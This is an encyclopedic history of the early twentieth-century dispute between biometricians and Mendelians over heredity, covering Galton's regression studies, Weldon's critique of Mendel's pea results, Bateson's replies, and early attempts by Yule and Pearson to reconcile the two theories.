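# The biometrician–Mendelian controversy over heredity and Fisher's 1918 reconciliation

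## Heredity studied by measurement and by discrete types before 1900

The biometrician–Mendelian controversy was a dispute among British biologists over how offspring inherit their parents' characters and what kind of variation gives rise to new species. It peaked in the first years of the twentieth century. The biometricians, led by the mathematician Karl Pearson and the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon, measured whole populations and calculated how closely relatives resembled one another. The Mendelians, led by the Cambridge biologist William Bateson, crossed distinct types of plant or animal and counted the kinds of offspring. In 1918 the statistician R. A. Fisher argued mathematically that Mendelian laws could produce the measured resemblances if many inherited units acted on the same character. Bernardo (2020), in *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding*, traces the origin of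 quantitative genetics, the study of characters that vary by degree, to the aftermath of this dispute.

Researchers developed both approaches to heredity, by measurement and by discrete types, before 1900. During that time, almost no one noticed the paper by Gregor Mendel, after whom the Mendelians were later named.

### Galton's study of height

Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, began his measurements of heredity with sweet peas. In the 1870s he sorted seeds into seven sizes, sent sets to friends around Britain with planting instructions, and measured the seeds that came back. Large seeds had offspring smaller than themselves. On average, offspring deviated from a central size by only a third as much as their parent seeds. Nearly all the parent seeds were larger than that central size, so, as Galton admitted, the experiment hardly tested whether very small seeds have larger offspring.

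Galton wanted evidence about people, so he offered prizes for family records. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), he analysed the heights of 928 adult children of 205 couples. He multiplied every woman's height by 1.08 to make it comparable with a man's, then averaged each couple's heights to get a "mid-parent" height. The mean height of the population was 68¼ inches, and children deviated from it, on average, two-thirds as far as their mid-parent did.

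When couples have a mid-parent height of 71¼ inches, which is 3 inches above the mean, their children will average 70¼ inches, or 2 inches above the mean. Couples 3 inches below the mean will have children averaging 66¼ inches. Individual children varied around these averages, and half of the children of similar couples fell within 1.5 inches of their group's average. Galton called the pattern regression towards mediocrity, and statisticians now call it regression towards the mean.

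Galton explained regression by proposing that a child inherits partly from remoter ancestors, who taken together are average and so dilute the parents' peculiarity. But he also noticed that the same table shows regression when read backwards. Men who stood 3 inches above the mean had mid-parents only about 1 inch above it. Dilution by ancestors cannot account for this, since parents don't inherit from their children. Galton reasoned that people near the average are so common that an exceptional man is more often the unusual son of middling parents than the typical son of exceptional ones. Regression appears in both directions wherever two measurements are imperfectly correlated, and it doesn't require any force that pulls families back to the average.

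Variance and correlation, two statistical ideas used throughout the dispute, are easiest to see in this data. Variance is the mean squared deviation from the average, and the variances of independent causes add. Correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measurements vary together. Galton did not yet have the correlation coefficient in 1886, but it can be calculated from his figures. The slope was 2/3 for predicting a child's height from the mid-parent's and 1/3 for predicting the mid-parent's height from the child's. The correlation is the square root of the product of these slopes, about 0.47. For a single parent, Galton gave the slope as one-third in *Natural Inheritance* (1889), and since parents and children vary about equally, the correlation is also about one-third.

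Pearson later reanalysed Galton's records together with better ones and, as Bernardo reports, found average correlations of 0.51 between parents and children and 0.53 between siblings. Part of the gap may come from random errors in the family records, which lower a correlation. Galton often could not tell whether people had been measured in their shoes, and he reckoned that a typical entry had an even chance of being wrong by more than two-thirds of an inch.

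Galton also asked how the spread of heights in a population can stay the same from one generation to the next if the children of tall and short parents tend to be closer to the average than their parents. He answered with an equation in which new variation among children replaces the variation lost through averaging and regression. Averaging two unrelated parents halves the variance, and regression to two-thirds of the mid-parent's deviation multiplies what is left by 4/9, so only 2/9 of the population's variance passes down through the mid-parents. The other 7/9 must arise among children whose mid-parents are alike. In Galton's measurements, half the population lay within 1.7 inches of the mean, and half the children of similar mid-parents lay within 1.5 inches of theirs. The ratio of the squares is 0.78, which closely matches the predicted 7/9. The equation did not explain why brothers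 and sisters differ so much.

Galton chose height because it is the sum of more than a hundred separate parts, including about fifty bones and the cartilages between them. A sum of many small, independent quantities tends to follow the bell-shaped curve that the Victorians called the law of error, and heights did follow it. Fisher would later place the many small elements in the hereditary material instead of in the parts of the body.

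Height also seemed to blend. Among families with six or more children, Galton compared those whose parents were nearly equal in height with those whose parents differed by five inches or more. If children simply took after one parent or the other, heights should have varied much more within families in the second group. They varied only slightly more, with 36 per cent of children coming within an inch of their family's average, against 42 per cent in the first group. Galton recorded a faint tendency for the children of the most unequal couples to fall into two sets, one taking after each parent, but it was too slight to show in his summary table and he set it aside.

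Galton also simplified the arithmetic by assuming that people do not choose spouses by height, meaning no assortative mating (mating in which partners resemble each other more than chance would produce). He sorted husbands and wives into tall, medium and short. The entries in his table give 27 marriages of tall with tall or short with short, and 26 of tall with short, although he misadded the second figure as 32. Chance alone would give about 26 of each. With 205 couples in three coarse groups, these counts could not rule out a moderate preference.

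### The law of ancestral heredity

Galton proposed that each generation of ancestors contributes to the prediction of a child's characteristics, such as height, and that more remote generations contribute less. This became known as the law of ancestral heredity. In its 1886 form, the two parents together contribute one-half, the four grandparents one-quarter, the eight great-grandparents one-eighth, and so on, so that the shares add up to one. Each parent therefore contributes one-quarter and each grandparent one-sixteenth.

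Galton derived the fractions loosely. He reasoned that if a mid-parent deviates by some amount *a*, then by the backward regression the grandparents probably deviated by *a*/3, the generation before by *a*/9, and so on, for a total of 3*a*/2. But the children deviate by only 2*a*/3, so he inferred that part of the ancestral contribution is lost in transmission and tried two assumptions about how. If every generation's contribution shrinks by the same proportion, the parents' share is 4/9. If the contribution shrinks again at each transmission, their share is 6/11. Both are near one-half, so he took one-half. He used no measurements of actual grandparents in the calculation, and wrote that he lacked the data to settle the matter directly. In 1898 Pearson rebuilt the law as a formula for predicting an individual from all its ancestry, with weights that depend on observed correlations. This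 version was a statistical statement about populations and assumed no particular mechanism of inheritance.

### Biometry and small differences

Around 1890 Weldon began to apply Galton's methods to wild animals. He measured large numbers of shrimps and then shore crabs, and found that most of their dimensions followed the same bell-shaped curve as human height. Pearson, Weldon's fellow professor at University College London, taught applied mathematics and supplied the theory: a working formula for correlation, methods for fitting curves to skewed data, and an extension of regression to many relatives at once. This combination of mass measurement and statistics was called biometry.

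Pearson and Weldon thought that natural selection worked mainly on small continuous differences, as Darwin had. Such differences are present in every population and every generation, whereas striking abnormalities are rare and often harmful. Small differences and their effects can also be measured. If animals on one side of the average die sooner than those on the other, the survivors' average shifts. Weldon looked for such a shift in the crabs of Plymouth Sound. In 1898 he reported that the front of the shell had become narrower, relative to the crab's length, over the previous five years, and he blamed the increasing silt in the water. When he kept crabs in muddy tanks, the survivors had narrower fronts on average than those that died. This was fairly direct evidence of selective death, but it did not establish that a narrow front is inherited.

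Galton's regression linked selection to inheritance, but it left unclear whether the effects of selection would last. If only couples whose mid-parent height was 3 inches above average had children, the next generation would be 2 inches taller on average, but later generations might return to the old average. Galton defined a type as the form towards which the offspring of deviating parents regress, and he left open whether, beyond some limit, regression stops and a new type begins. On that view, lasting change requires a jump to a new type, since smaller changes are temporary.

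Pearson replied that ancestry sets the point towards which offspring regress, so the point moves when the ancestry changes. Suppose that parents, grandparents and great-grandparents all stood 3 inches above the old mean and that all earlier ancestors were average. Galton's fractions then give the children an expected deviation of 3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8), or about 2.6 inches, which approaches 3 as selection continues. The argument that small differences could build a new species therefore depended a good deal on the ancestral law, which helps to explain why the biometricians later defended it so hard.

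### Bateson's case for discontinuous steps

William Bateson turned to the study of variation after becoming disappointed with embryology as a way to trace ancestry. He had studied the development of *Balanoglossus*, a burrowing marine worm, hoping to work out the ancestry of the vertebrates. In the preface to *Materials for the Study of Variation* (1894), he complained that arguments about descent rested on assuming that a certain variation had occurred and had been useful. Able people reached opposite conclusions about the origin of vertebrates from the same anatomical facts. He argued that more facts of the same sort would not help, and that the naturalist's first duty was to find out which variations really occur.

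Most of the book is a catalogue of them, including extra ribs and teeth, fused eyes in bees, additional fingers and toes in people, cats, horses and pigs, and extra legs in insects. Bateson numbered the cases and kept them apart from his comments, so that a later worker could discard the comments and keep the facts. He distinguished meristic variation, which affects the number and arrangement of repeated parts, from substantive variation, which affects qualities such as colour or size, and he found discontinuity in both. An extra finger, for example, does not usually arise by imperceptible degrees.

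Bateson built on the catalogue to argue that the gaps between species must come from gaps in variation itself, not from the environment. Species are mostly distinct, with few intermediates, yet the environments they live in shade into one another. In *Materials for the Study of Variation* he held that such discontinuity belongs to the nature of organisms and does not depend directly on natural selection. A jump would also avoid a problem that troubled many Darwinians, because a variation that doesn't blend survives intact. If characters blend, a single favoured individual that mates with ordinary ones has offspring with half its advantage and grandchildren with a quarter, and intercrossing soon swamps the novelty.

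A long list of abnormalities establishes that large variations occur, but not that species formed from them. Extinction of the intermediate forms could have left gaps between species even if every step had been small.

Bateson was still open to measurement at this stage. In an 1892 paper, he and Brindley used Galton's curves to ask whether the curves for some characters have two peaks, where the curve for human height has one. Bateson had found enormous numbers of earwigs on the Farne Islands, off Northumberland, and some of the males had unusually long forceps. He and Brindley laid out 583 adult males on gummed graph paper and measured the forceps to the nearest half millimetre. Short and long forceps were both common, and intermediate lengths were scarce. They found a similar pattern in a horned beetle from Java. Males with moderately long and moderately short horns were about equally numerous,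 with few in between.

Two peaks in a distribution are evidence of two forms, but the forms could differ because of feeding or heredity, and only breeding can show which. By 1897 Bateson was reporting crosses that Edith Saunders had made in Cambridge between hairy and smooth plants of the alpine herb *Biscutella laevigata*. Once fully grown, the crossbred plants were again mostly hairy or smooth, with no general shift towards an intermediate form. The characters had not blended, but Bateson had no rule for predicting their proportions.

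### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel, a monk at Brünn in Moravia (now Brno), had published such a rule in 1866, after eight years of crossing garden peas. *Experiments on Plant Hybrids by Gregor Mendel* (Abbott and Fairbanks, 2016) is a modern English translation of his paper. Pea flowers are closed and normally fertilise themselves, which keeps out stray pollen. Mendel tested 34 varieties for two years, kept 22 that bred true, and chose seven characters that each had two sharply distinct forms, such as round or wrinkled seeds, yellow or green seeds, and long or short stems. He left out characters that differed only by "more or less", because he could not sort those plants with certainty.

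When Mendel crossed two true-breeding forms, the hybrids all looked like one of the parents. He called the form that showed in the hybrids dominant and the form that vanished recessive. He then let the hybrids fertilise themselves, and the recessive form came back unchanged in about a quarter of the offspring. In one experiment, 5,474 of 7,324 seeds were round and 1,850 were wrinkled, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. In another, 6,022 of 8,023 seeds were yellow and 2,001 were green, a ratio of 3.01 to 1.

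The explanation needs a few terms, most of which geneticists introduced after Mendel. A factor is a discrete inherited unit, now called a gene, and each plant carries two copies of it. The alternative forms of a factor are its alleles, here *A* for round and *a* for wrinkled. A plant with two like alleles (*AA* or *aa*) is a homozygote, and a plant with one of each (*Aa*) is a heterozygote. When a plant forms eggs or pollen its two alleles separate, and each egg or pollen grain receives one of them at random. This separation is called segregation. In a heterozygote, then, half of the eggs carry *A* and half carry *a*, and the same holds for the pollen. If two heterozygotes cross, four combinations are equally likely:

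| | Pollen *A* (1/2) | Pollen *a* (1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Egg *A* (1/2) | *AA* (1/4) | *Aa* (1/4) |
| Egg *a* (1/2) | *Aa* (1/4) | *aa* (1/4) |

The offspring are *AA*, *Aa* and *aa* in the proportions 1:2:1. Because *Aa* seeds look just like *AA* seeds, an observer counts three round seeds for every wrinkled one.

Mendel checked whether the 3 in the 3:1 ratio of round to wrinkled seeds consisted of a 1 and a 2. If it did, a third of the round seeds should breed true and two-thirds should again give both kinds. Of 565 plants that he raised from round seeds, 193 bred true and 372 did not. In a more searching test, he crossed hybrids for two characters, seed shape and seed colour, with plants that were recessive for both. The recessive parent's alleles cannot hide the hybrid's, so the offspring reveal the kinds of egg or pollen that the hybrid made, and there should be four kinds in equal numbers.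 Mendel obtained 31, 26, 27 and 26 seeds with the hybrid as the seed plant, and 24, 25, 22 and 27 with the hybrid as the pollen plant. These roughly equal numbers also showed that the two characters were inherited independently.

Segregation and dominance are separate, though Mendel's peas display them together. In Fisher's mathematics, dominance is the departure of the heterozygote from the midpoint between the two homozygotes. It is complete, or nearly so, in the seven pea characters. Mackay and Anholt (2022) point out in *Gregor Mendel's legacy in quantitative genetics* that Mendel left aside characters whose hybrids were intermediate. But alleles can segregate without dominance, in which case the three kinds of offspring would all look different and the visible ratio would be 1:2:1.

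### Smooth curves and separate classes

In 1900 Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak independently rediscovered Mendel's results, and biologists now had two bodies of careful quantitative work that seemed to show different patterns of inheritance. The contrast was clearest for height, the one character that Galton and Mendel had both studied. Among the offspring of Mendel's hybrids, 787 plants had long stems and 277 had short ones, and he saw no transitional forms. Heights in Galton's English families followed a single bell-shaped curve, with medium heights the most common, and the children of a tall and a short parent clustered around a height between those of their parents. One factor with two alleles produces two classes, or three if the heterozygote is distinguishable, but most of the visible variation in natural populations was continuous.

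Each party could therefore treat the other's evidence as marginal. To those who studied crabs and human stature, Mendel's ratios looked like a peculiarity of garden varieties that he had selected for their sharp contrasts. Researchers who worked with crosses had nothing to count when a character did not fall into distinct classes. Some drew a stronger conclusion. As Bernardo recounts, the lack of distinct classes suggested to the Mendelians that continuous characters are not heritable at all, and de Vries even treated discontinuity as a test of whether a character could be transmitted. This was hard to reconcile with Galton's figures, which showed that tall parents had taller children than short parents did, unless one attributed the whole resemblance to upbringing.

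Mendel had encountered a graded character and suggested how his factors might produce it. He crossed a white-flowered bean with a purple-red one, and 31 of the hybrids' descendants flowered. Only one was white, and the others ranged from purple-red to pale violet. He proposed that the colour might be a compound of two or more independent characters, each of which followed the rule for peas. With two such characters, one plant in 16 would be white, and with three, one in 64. The various combinations would produce a range of shades in between. He called this a mere supposition, supported only by one very imperfect experiment on nearly sterile plants.

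## The dispute between Bateson, Weldon and Pearson, 1900 to 1906

Bateson and Weldon met as students at Cambridge and were friends for more than a decade, arguing about variation in teasing letters. They began to fall out in 1894, when Weldon reviewed Bateson's *Materials for the Study of Variation* in *Nature*. He admired its collection of facts but rejected its case for evolution by jumps, and he complained that Bateson had never defined discontinuous variation exactly. A year later, an exchange in the same journal began over whether gardeners had produced modern florists' flowers gradually or from sudden "sports", and ended with Weldon accusing Bateson of carelessness with his sources (Davis 2022, *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics*).

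### Homotyposis and a new journal

Pearson entered the quarrel in 1900 with a paper for the Royal Society on what he called homotyposis, the resemblance between parts of the same kind in one individual. Leaves from the same tree, for example, are more alike than leaves from different trees. Pearson expressed the resemblance as a correlation, which averaged a little under one-half in his plant material, close to the correlation between brothers. He inferred that heredity might be a case of homotyposis. A parent's eggs or sperm are also parts of the same kind produced by one body, so brothers might resemble each other for the same reason that leaves from one tree do.

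Bateson refereed the paper and objected that Pearson's measurements mixed chance variation among leaves with regular differences between leaves in different positions. The objection had some merit. In 1902 Agnes Fry reported that in eight mulberry trees she studied, deeply cut leaves grew on the lower twigs and boughs and never high up, so a correlation between leaves would depend on where the collector picked them.

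The Society circulated Bateson's criticism before Pearson's full paper was published, and Pearson and Weldon concluded that they could not count on it for a fair hearing. As Davis recounts, Weldon complained to Pearson that most biologists still thought numbers meant nothing, and asked whether a journal would be too expensive. Pearson and Weldon published the first issue of *Biometrika* in 1901, in consultation with Galton.

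### Weldon's critique of the pea results

Bateson had meanwhile become Mendel's chief advocate in Britain. Soon after the rediscovery of 1900, he wrote to Galton that Mendel's work was one of the most remarkable investigations of heredity yet made. Bateson and Saunders's *Experimental Studies in the Physiology of Heredity* (1902), submitted to the Royal Society in December 1901, described Mendelian inheritance in both plants and animals. Weldon was interested too. In The Scientist's *Mendel in the Hot Seat, 1902*, the historian Gregory Radick describes Mendel's paper as very exciting and possibly the key to a new quantitative science of inheritance.

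"Mendel's Laws of Alternative Inheritance in Peas" (Weldon 1902), published in *Biometrika*, began by testing Mendel's figures. If each of *n* seeds has a 3/4 chance of being round, the number of round seeds has a "probable error" of 0.674 × √(*n* × 3/4 × 1/4), and half of all trials will fall within that distance of the expected number. For Mendel's 7,324 seeds, the expected number is 5,493, with a probable error of 25. Mendel counted 5,474, only 19 fewer. Just one of his seven 3:1 ratios missed by more than its probable error, when three or four would be expected by chance. Weldon put the odds at about 16 to 1 that a repetition of the experiments would fit the theory less well. In print he presented this as a reason to admire the work, but Davis writes that Weldon and Pearson thought the ratios too good to be true.

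Weldon's objection was to the generality of the results. He had examined about twenty commercial varieties of pea and found that in many of them the colours and shapes graded into one another. To describe colour he peeled a sample of a variety called Telephone and picked out 18 peas that ran from deep green to orange-yellow. He arranged them in six grades and published a photographic plate of them, so that other naturalists could compare their own seeds. He then sorted several varieties against this scale, including Telephone and its parent variety, Telegraph:

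| Sample | 1 (deep green) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (orange-yellow) | Piebald | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph | 354 | 95 | 47 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 64 | 576 |
| Telephone, from Carter | 191 | 289 | 195 | 59 | 38 | 38 | 133 | 943 |
| Telephone, from Sutton | 13 | 83 | 112 | 32 | 15 | 13 | 43 | 311 |

In both samples of Telephone, intermediate colours were the most common, and many piebald seeds had one half greener than the other. Seed shape also varied by degrees. Of 500 Telegraph seeds, 242 fell into the smoothest of four groups, 228 into the next, 28 into the third and 2 into the most wrinkled.

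The history of these peas made the gradation awkward for Mendel's theory. Telegraph came on the market in 1876, and its breeder said the whole stock descended from a single cross-fertilised flower. Peas normally self-fertilise, which halves the proportion of heterozygotes in every generation. After 25 generations, only about one plant in 33 million should still have borne both round and wrinkled seeds, and the rest should have borne only one kind. Weldon found every condition in between. He called it "clearly absurd" to suppose that dominance and segregation had produced a variety like Telephone.

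Weldon also argued that two-category labels hide such facts, because "wrinkled" and "round" each cover a wide range of seeds. Seed merchants had crossed Daisy, a wrinkled pea, with the smooth pea Lightning to produce a wrinkled variety called Early Morn. Early Morn shares Daisy's label, but in Weldon's photographs its wrinkles look nothing like Daisy's and much more like those of Telephone, a relative of Daisy. He pointed out that even where dominance held, it meant only that the offspring of two variable races fell somewhere within the dominant category. He did not claim that the categories were always arbitrary, and wrote that in many races the most wrinkled "smooth" seed was still far smoother than the smoothest "wrinkled" one.

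Weldon's last argument was that a character's effect on the offspring depends on how far the parent's ancestors had it, as well as on the parent itself. Parents with the same label could give different results when crossed. Ordinary piebald mice paired with albinos commonly produced both piebald and albino young, but piebald Japanese mice paired with albinos produced young that looked like wild mice or were almost black. Weldon considered "the neglect of ancestry" the fundamental mistake of all work based on Mendel's method. Growing conditions also seemed to affect the result. The breeder of Telegraph had reported that a large proportion of the peas he sowed from one lot in January came up as the pale variety, and an earlier botanist had seen the green tinge of some hybrid seeds fade as they dried.

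### Bateson's reply

Bateson (1902) answered Weldon's critique by March of that year in *Mendel's Principles of Heredity*. The book included an English translation of Mendel's paper, so that readers could judge it for themselves, and a defence more than a hundred pages long. Bateson wrote that he had read the critique "with a regret approaching to indignation", and was openly scornful of Weldon.

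Bateson's main reply was that Weldon had attacked the wrong proposition. Mendel's discovery was segregation, which Bateson called the purity of the germ-cells, and it did not depend on what the hybrids looked like. Mendel never stated a law of dominance, and he had noted that his hybrids flowered at a time almost exactly midway between their parents' times. Bateson also guessed that some of the varieties Mendel left out of his experiments had ill-defined characters or irregular dominance. In about 80 crosses of his own, Bateson saw no exception to the dominance of yellow over green, but one apparently clear case in which wrinkled dominated round.

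Bateson granted that peas of every shape between round and wrinkled exist, but he denied that this contradicted Mendel, who had explained how existing characters are transmitted, not how new variations arise. He thought seed shape probably depended on several pairs of factors, in which case intermediate shapes were to be expected. He also objected to the use of Telephone, a notoriously mixed variety, because a test of Mendel's rule needs pure parents, each producing only one kind of egg or pollen. Telephone had supplied both Weldon's colour scale and the clearest cases of green dominating yellow.

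Several of Weldon's older examples failed because the recorded colour could have been that of the seed coat. The coat of a pea is part of the mother plant, and only the seed leaves inside belong to the next generation, so anyone who wants to know the colour of a hybrid pea with an opaque coat must peel it. Weldon had cited a cross from the 1820s in which four hybrid seeds looked green like their mother's. Bateson found an old trial report that gave the mother's variety a thick bluish skin, which could easily have concealed yellow seed leaves. He argued that another set of exceptions, from Karl Friedrich von Gärtner's experiments of the 1840s, came from seeds described with their coats still on. Darwin had cited the same experiments as evidence about the skin of the pea.

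Bateson agreed that growing conditions affect seed colour, but he treated their effects as damage. When a green pea bursts while ripening, the exposed part turns yellow, and weevils also cause irregular colours. In his garden, about 20 per cent of the seeds from the green variety Laxton's Alpha were yellow. None of these germinated, which suggested to him that they were diseased or weathered.

Bateson conceded nothing on the role of ancestry. A wrinkled pea produced by two hybrids carries two alleles for wrinkled, so it should breed exactly like one from a line that has never been crossed. Galton and Pearson's law, by contrast, included every ancestor in the calculation. Bateson compared a character to a chemical element, which forms the same compounds however long it has been kept pure. When parents that looked alike bred differently, the breeder had to find out what kinds of egg and pollen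 they were producing at the time.

Weldon had made no crosses of his own for the critique. His case against segregation rested on commercial stocks, and a little accidental crossing or mixing of seed over 25 years could have produced the gradations he saw. His point about labels was stronger, and Bateson conceded much of it. Bateson offered four possible explanations for an exceptional cross: dominance might fail, the offspring might take after one parent only, the hybrid might have a new character peculiar to itself, or a fresh variation might have arisen. This weakened his defence, because with so many explanations available, no surprising hybrid could count against the theory by itself. Bateson said that experiments could test each explanation, usually by breeding further generations.

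In the middle of the polemic, Bateson asked whether characters that blend completely in the offspring might still come from germ-cells that do not blend. He said the question needed very careful inquiry and recommended it to people who knew more about statistical methods than he did.

### Mice, horses and the 1904 meeting

The argument soon moved from peas to animals. According to Shan's *Beyond Mendelism and Biometry*, in 1902 A. D. Darbishire, a former student of Weldon's, began crossing albino mice with Japanese waltzing mice, a breed that spins in circles, to test Mendel's theory. Weldon supervised the work. Darbishire held in his first report that dominance failed in the hybrids, but in his second he found some results "in possible accordance" with a form of the Mendelian hypothesis.

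In his third report, in 1903, Darbishire addressed the question of ancestry. On Mendel's theory, an albino born to two hybrid parents should breed like an albino from an all-albino line. Darbishire reported that some of his crosses did not fit this prediction. The French zoologist Lucien Cuénot had meanwhile found in his mice that an albino can carry hidden factors for coat colour. Two albinos may therefore look identical but breed differently without any influence from their more distant ancestors.

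The two sides met in public in August 1904, at the annual meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Cambridge. Bateson was president of the zoological section, and in his address on 18 August he defended Mendelism and called the statistical approach "a misleading instrument". The next morning Saunders presented results from garden stocks, and C. C. Hurst, another ally of Bateson's, presented results from rabbits. Both said these agreed with Mendel's theory. Darbishire spoke between them and admitted that some of his mouse results seemed to support it too.

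Weldon then opened the discussion by arguing that, until there were better experiments and more careful descriptions, biologists should prefer Galton and Pearson's purely descriptive statements to a "cumbrous and undemonstrable gametic mechanism". Bateson answered that only the Mendelian hypothesis could connect a mass of facts that had seemed incoherent. Pearson proposed a three-year truce, arguing that investigation rather than debate would settle the matter.

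The best-known details of the meeting come from people who had taken sides. In 1906, Pearson recalled Bateson holding up the volumes of *Biometrika* as proof of the biometricians' folly and refusing the truce. R. C. Punnett, Bateson's collaborator, wrote in 1950 that Bateson had won completely. The report in *Nature* at the time was calmer, and it records the chairman's closing remark that the debate had been of much value.

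The last clash was over the coat colour of racehorses. Late in 1905 Hurst told the Royal Society that thoroughbred stud books showed chestnut to be recessive to bay and brown. If he was right, two chestnut parents should have only chestnut foals. Weldon searched the same books and found entries for chestnut pairs with bay or brown foals. Hurst and Bateson blamed mistakes in the entries, so the disagreement depended on how reliable the records were. Later geneticists confirmed that chestnut is recessive.

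Weldon was still working through the stud books in the spring of 1906. Davis relates that he had refused for months to rest, saying that he could not "leave this thing unsettled". He fell ill during an Easter holiday and died of pneumonia in April, aged 46. Pearson believed that overwork had contributed to Weldon's death. The British dispute became much less heated without him, although Pearson kept criticizing Mendelism for years.

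### Four questions in one quarrel

Bateson, Weldon and Pearson argued about at least four separate questions as if the answer to one settled the others.

Bateson, Weldon and Pearson were closer than they sounded on whether variation is discrete or continuous, and disagreed more about which kind was common and important. Bateson insisted on discrete differences but accepted that peas come in every intermediate shape. Weldon accepted that some variation is discontinuous, including many of the differences between races of peas. Pearson worked mainly on measurements that vary smoothly, but by 1900 he had proposed a separate statistical rule for characters such as coat colour that fall into classes.

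They were further apart on which variation natural selection uses. Weldon wrote in 1895 that species generally change gradually, and Pearson still said in 1908 that evolution had not gone by leaps. Bateson thought that new forms arose in jumps, and he wrote that Mendel's discovery had confirmed discontinuous variation "once and for all". But a factor can segregate perfectly and still have a tiny effect, such as a tenth of an inch in height, so selection could work gradually on Mendelian differences. Bateson treated evidence for segregation as evidence for jumps, which gave gradualists a reason to resist Mendel's theory even though the theory did not require jumps.

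Bateson and Pearson meant different things when they asked whether ancestors beyond the parents matter. Bateson was asking what a parent passes on. If a breeder knows which alleles a pea plant carries, knowing its ancestry adds nothing. Pearson was asking what helps to predict the offspring when only the parents' appearance is known, and here pedigree is often useful. For example, two plants may grow from round seeds, one from a pure round line and the other from a self-fertilised hybrid. The second plant has a two-thirds chance of being a heterozygote. If both plants fertilise themselves, the first will have no wrinkled offspring, while an average of one in six of the second's will be wrinkled. A law of ancestry can therefore hold as a rule for prediction even if ancestors influence offspring only through the parents. The statistician George Udny Yule, a former assistant of Pearson's, argued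 in 1902 that Mendel's laws and ancestral heredity were consistent in this sense. Weldon made the stronger claim that ancestry altered the effect of the parent's own character, but the crosses he cited did not establish that.

The fourth question was about method. Bateson held that imprecise questions produce misleading answers, so crosses between known types must come before statistics. Yet he also wrote that the study of heredity must be built on statistical data, and Mendel's own ratios were statistics. Weldon supervised breeding experiments but insisted that only statistics could test Darwin's theory in wild populations. Pearson took the most extreme position of the three, holding that science describes phenomena and does not explain them. On that view, an accurate formula for the resemblance between relatives could be a complete theory of heredity, whatever happened in the germ-cells.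 The three were also divided by training, and Bateson admitted that he could not follow Pearson's algebra.

### Positions between the two camps

Shan argues that the labels "Mendelian" and "biometrician" are too coarse for several of the people involved. Darbishire is a clear case, because in 1905 and 1906 he published two papers to show that the two theories were compatible. He thought Mendel's laws described how an individual's germ-cells carry its characters, whereas the biometricians' laws described the proportions in which ancestral characters reappear in a whole population. He also wrote a fable about the Cambridge meeting in which a young man tells two parties of wizards that both may be right and pleases neither.

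Pearson's position was more mixed than his conduct in the quarrel suggests. In 1904 he took a generalised form of Mendel's theory seriously enough to work out its consequences for a whole population. His objection by then was to the claim that Mendel's rules were universal. In *Note on the Skin-Colour of the Crosses Between Negro and White*, Pearson (1909) wrote that even sceptics acknowledged Mendel's "paramount service" in drawing attention to segregation, but he complained that people too often forgot that segregation does not occur everywhere.

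From 1904 Weldon was writing a book called *Theory of Inheritance*, and the unfinished manuscript is now at University College London. In it he gave students of heredity two tasks: to measure how far differences among parents and other ancestors correlate with differences among their descendants, and to find the process in the germ-cells and the embryo that produces this relation. Shan points out that the second task separates Weldon from Pearson, for whom mechanism was secondary. Weldon wanted to combine the ancestral law and Galton's early theory of hereditary elements with recent work on cells, embryos and regeneration. By 1905 he said he hoped for a theory in which the Galtonian and Mendelian views "will be reconciled".

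The manuscript is good evidence of what Weldon intended, but he died before completing or testing the theory. He was still collecting exceptions to Mendel's rules in the last weeks of his life, so his wish for a reconciliation had not made him an ally of Bateson's. In 1908 Pearson published a mathematical paper in *Biometrika* on inheritance through discrete elements, drawing on some of Weldon's notes.

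## First attempts to derive the correlations from Mendel's laws, 1902 to 1910

One of the main ideas needed to reconcile the two schools was in print by the spring of 1902. In a short passage of their report to the Royal Society, which Queen's University's *William Bateson* reproduces, Bateson and Saunders wrote that human height must depend on more than one pair of alleles, and possibly on many. But "even so few as, say, four or five pairs" might produce a curve so nearly continuous that nobody would suspect the separate units behind it. Each pair allows three combinations (*AA*, *Aa* and *aa*), so four pairs allow 81 and five allow 243. They added that height is very sensitive to accidents of the environment, which would blur the classes further. OMIA's *Pioneers of Mendelian Inheritance in Animals* dates the printed report to between March and the middle of May 1902, when the quarrel over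 Weldon's peas was just beginning.

The passage relied on the distinction between segregation and dominance, which Bateson also used against Weldon. This distinction meant that even a blended character could come from unblended units. But Bateson and Saunders thought it quite possible that the germ-cells themselves varied continuously, and they recommended suspending judgment.

They called the law of ancestral heredity irreconcilable with Mendel's as an account of what germ-cells carry. Yet they suspected that it might describe some cases that were really Mendelian, because the two theories predicted the same ratios for two of the most common crosses. Both predicted three dominants to one recessive from two heterozygotes, and equal numbers of each from a heterozygote and a recessive. To tell the theories apart, a breeder would have to compare the second cross with one between a heterozygote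 and a pure dominant, which on Mendel's theory gives no recessives.

### Yule's paper of 1902

Yule argued in the first volume of the *New Phytologist*, also in 1902, that Mendel's laws and the ancestral law were consistent. This is easiest to see in a population that mates at random, with complete dominance and two equally common alleles. Of the parents who show the dominant character, one-third are *AA* and two-thirds are *Aa*, and on average one in six of their children will be recessive. If both of a dominant parent's parents also showed the dominant character, the parent is equally likely to be *AA* or *Aa*, and the expected share of recessive children falls to one in eight. If one of those grandparents was recessive, the parent must be *Aa*, and the share rises to one in four. Information about grandparents therefore improves the prediction, as the ancestral law requires.

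According to *The "Evolutionary Synthesis" of George Udny Yule* (2003), historians have generally claimed that Yule was the first to show how the two programmes could be joined, and that Weldon, Pearson and Bateson were too blinded by hostility to appreciate his argument. The hostility was real, but Pearson did try to derive the correlations between relatives from Mendel's laws. Hostility does not explain why his results did not match the measured correlations.

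### Pearson's model of 1904

Pearson considered a character that depends on many Mendelian factors. He assumed that all factors have equal effects, that the effects of different factors add, that dominance is complete, and that the two alleles of every factor are equally common. The last assumption suits a population descended from a cross between two pure races, since every first-generation hybrid carries one allele of each kind. He showed that if the hybrids and their descendants mate at random, *AA*, *Aa* and *aa* occur in the proportions 1:2:1 in every later generation.

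The correlation between parent and child can be calculated from a single factor. Let *AA* and *Aa* individuals both measure *a* above some reference point, and *aa* individuals *a* below it. On average, five in six children of a dominant parent also show the dominant form, so the children's average is 5*a*/6 − *a*/6, or 2*a*/3. A recessive parent has equal numbers of *Aa* and *aa* children, whose average is 0. Parents who differ by 2*a* therefore have children whose averages differ by 2*a*/3. The slope is one-third, and because parents and children vary equally, the correlation is also one-third.

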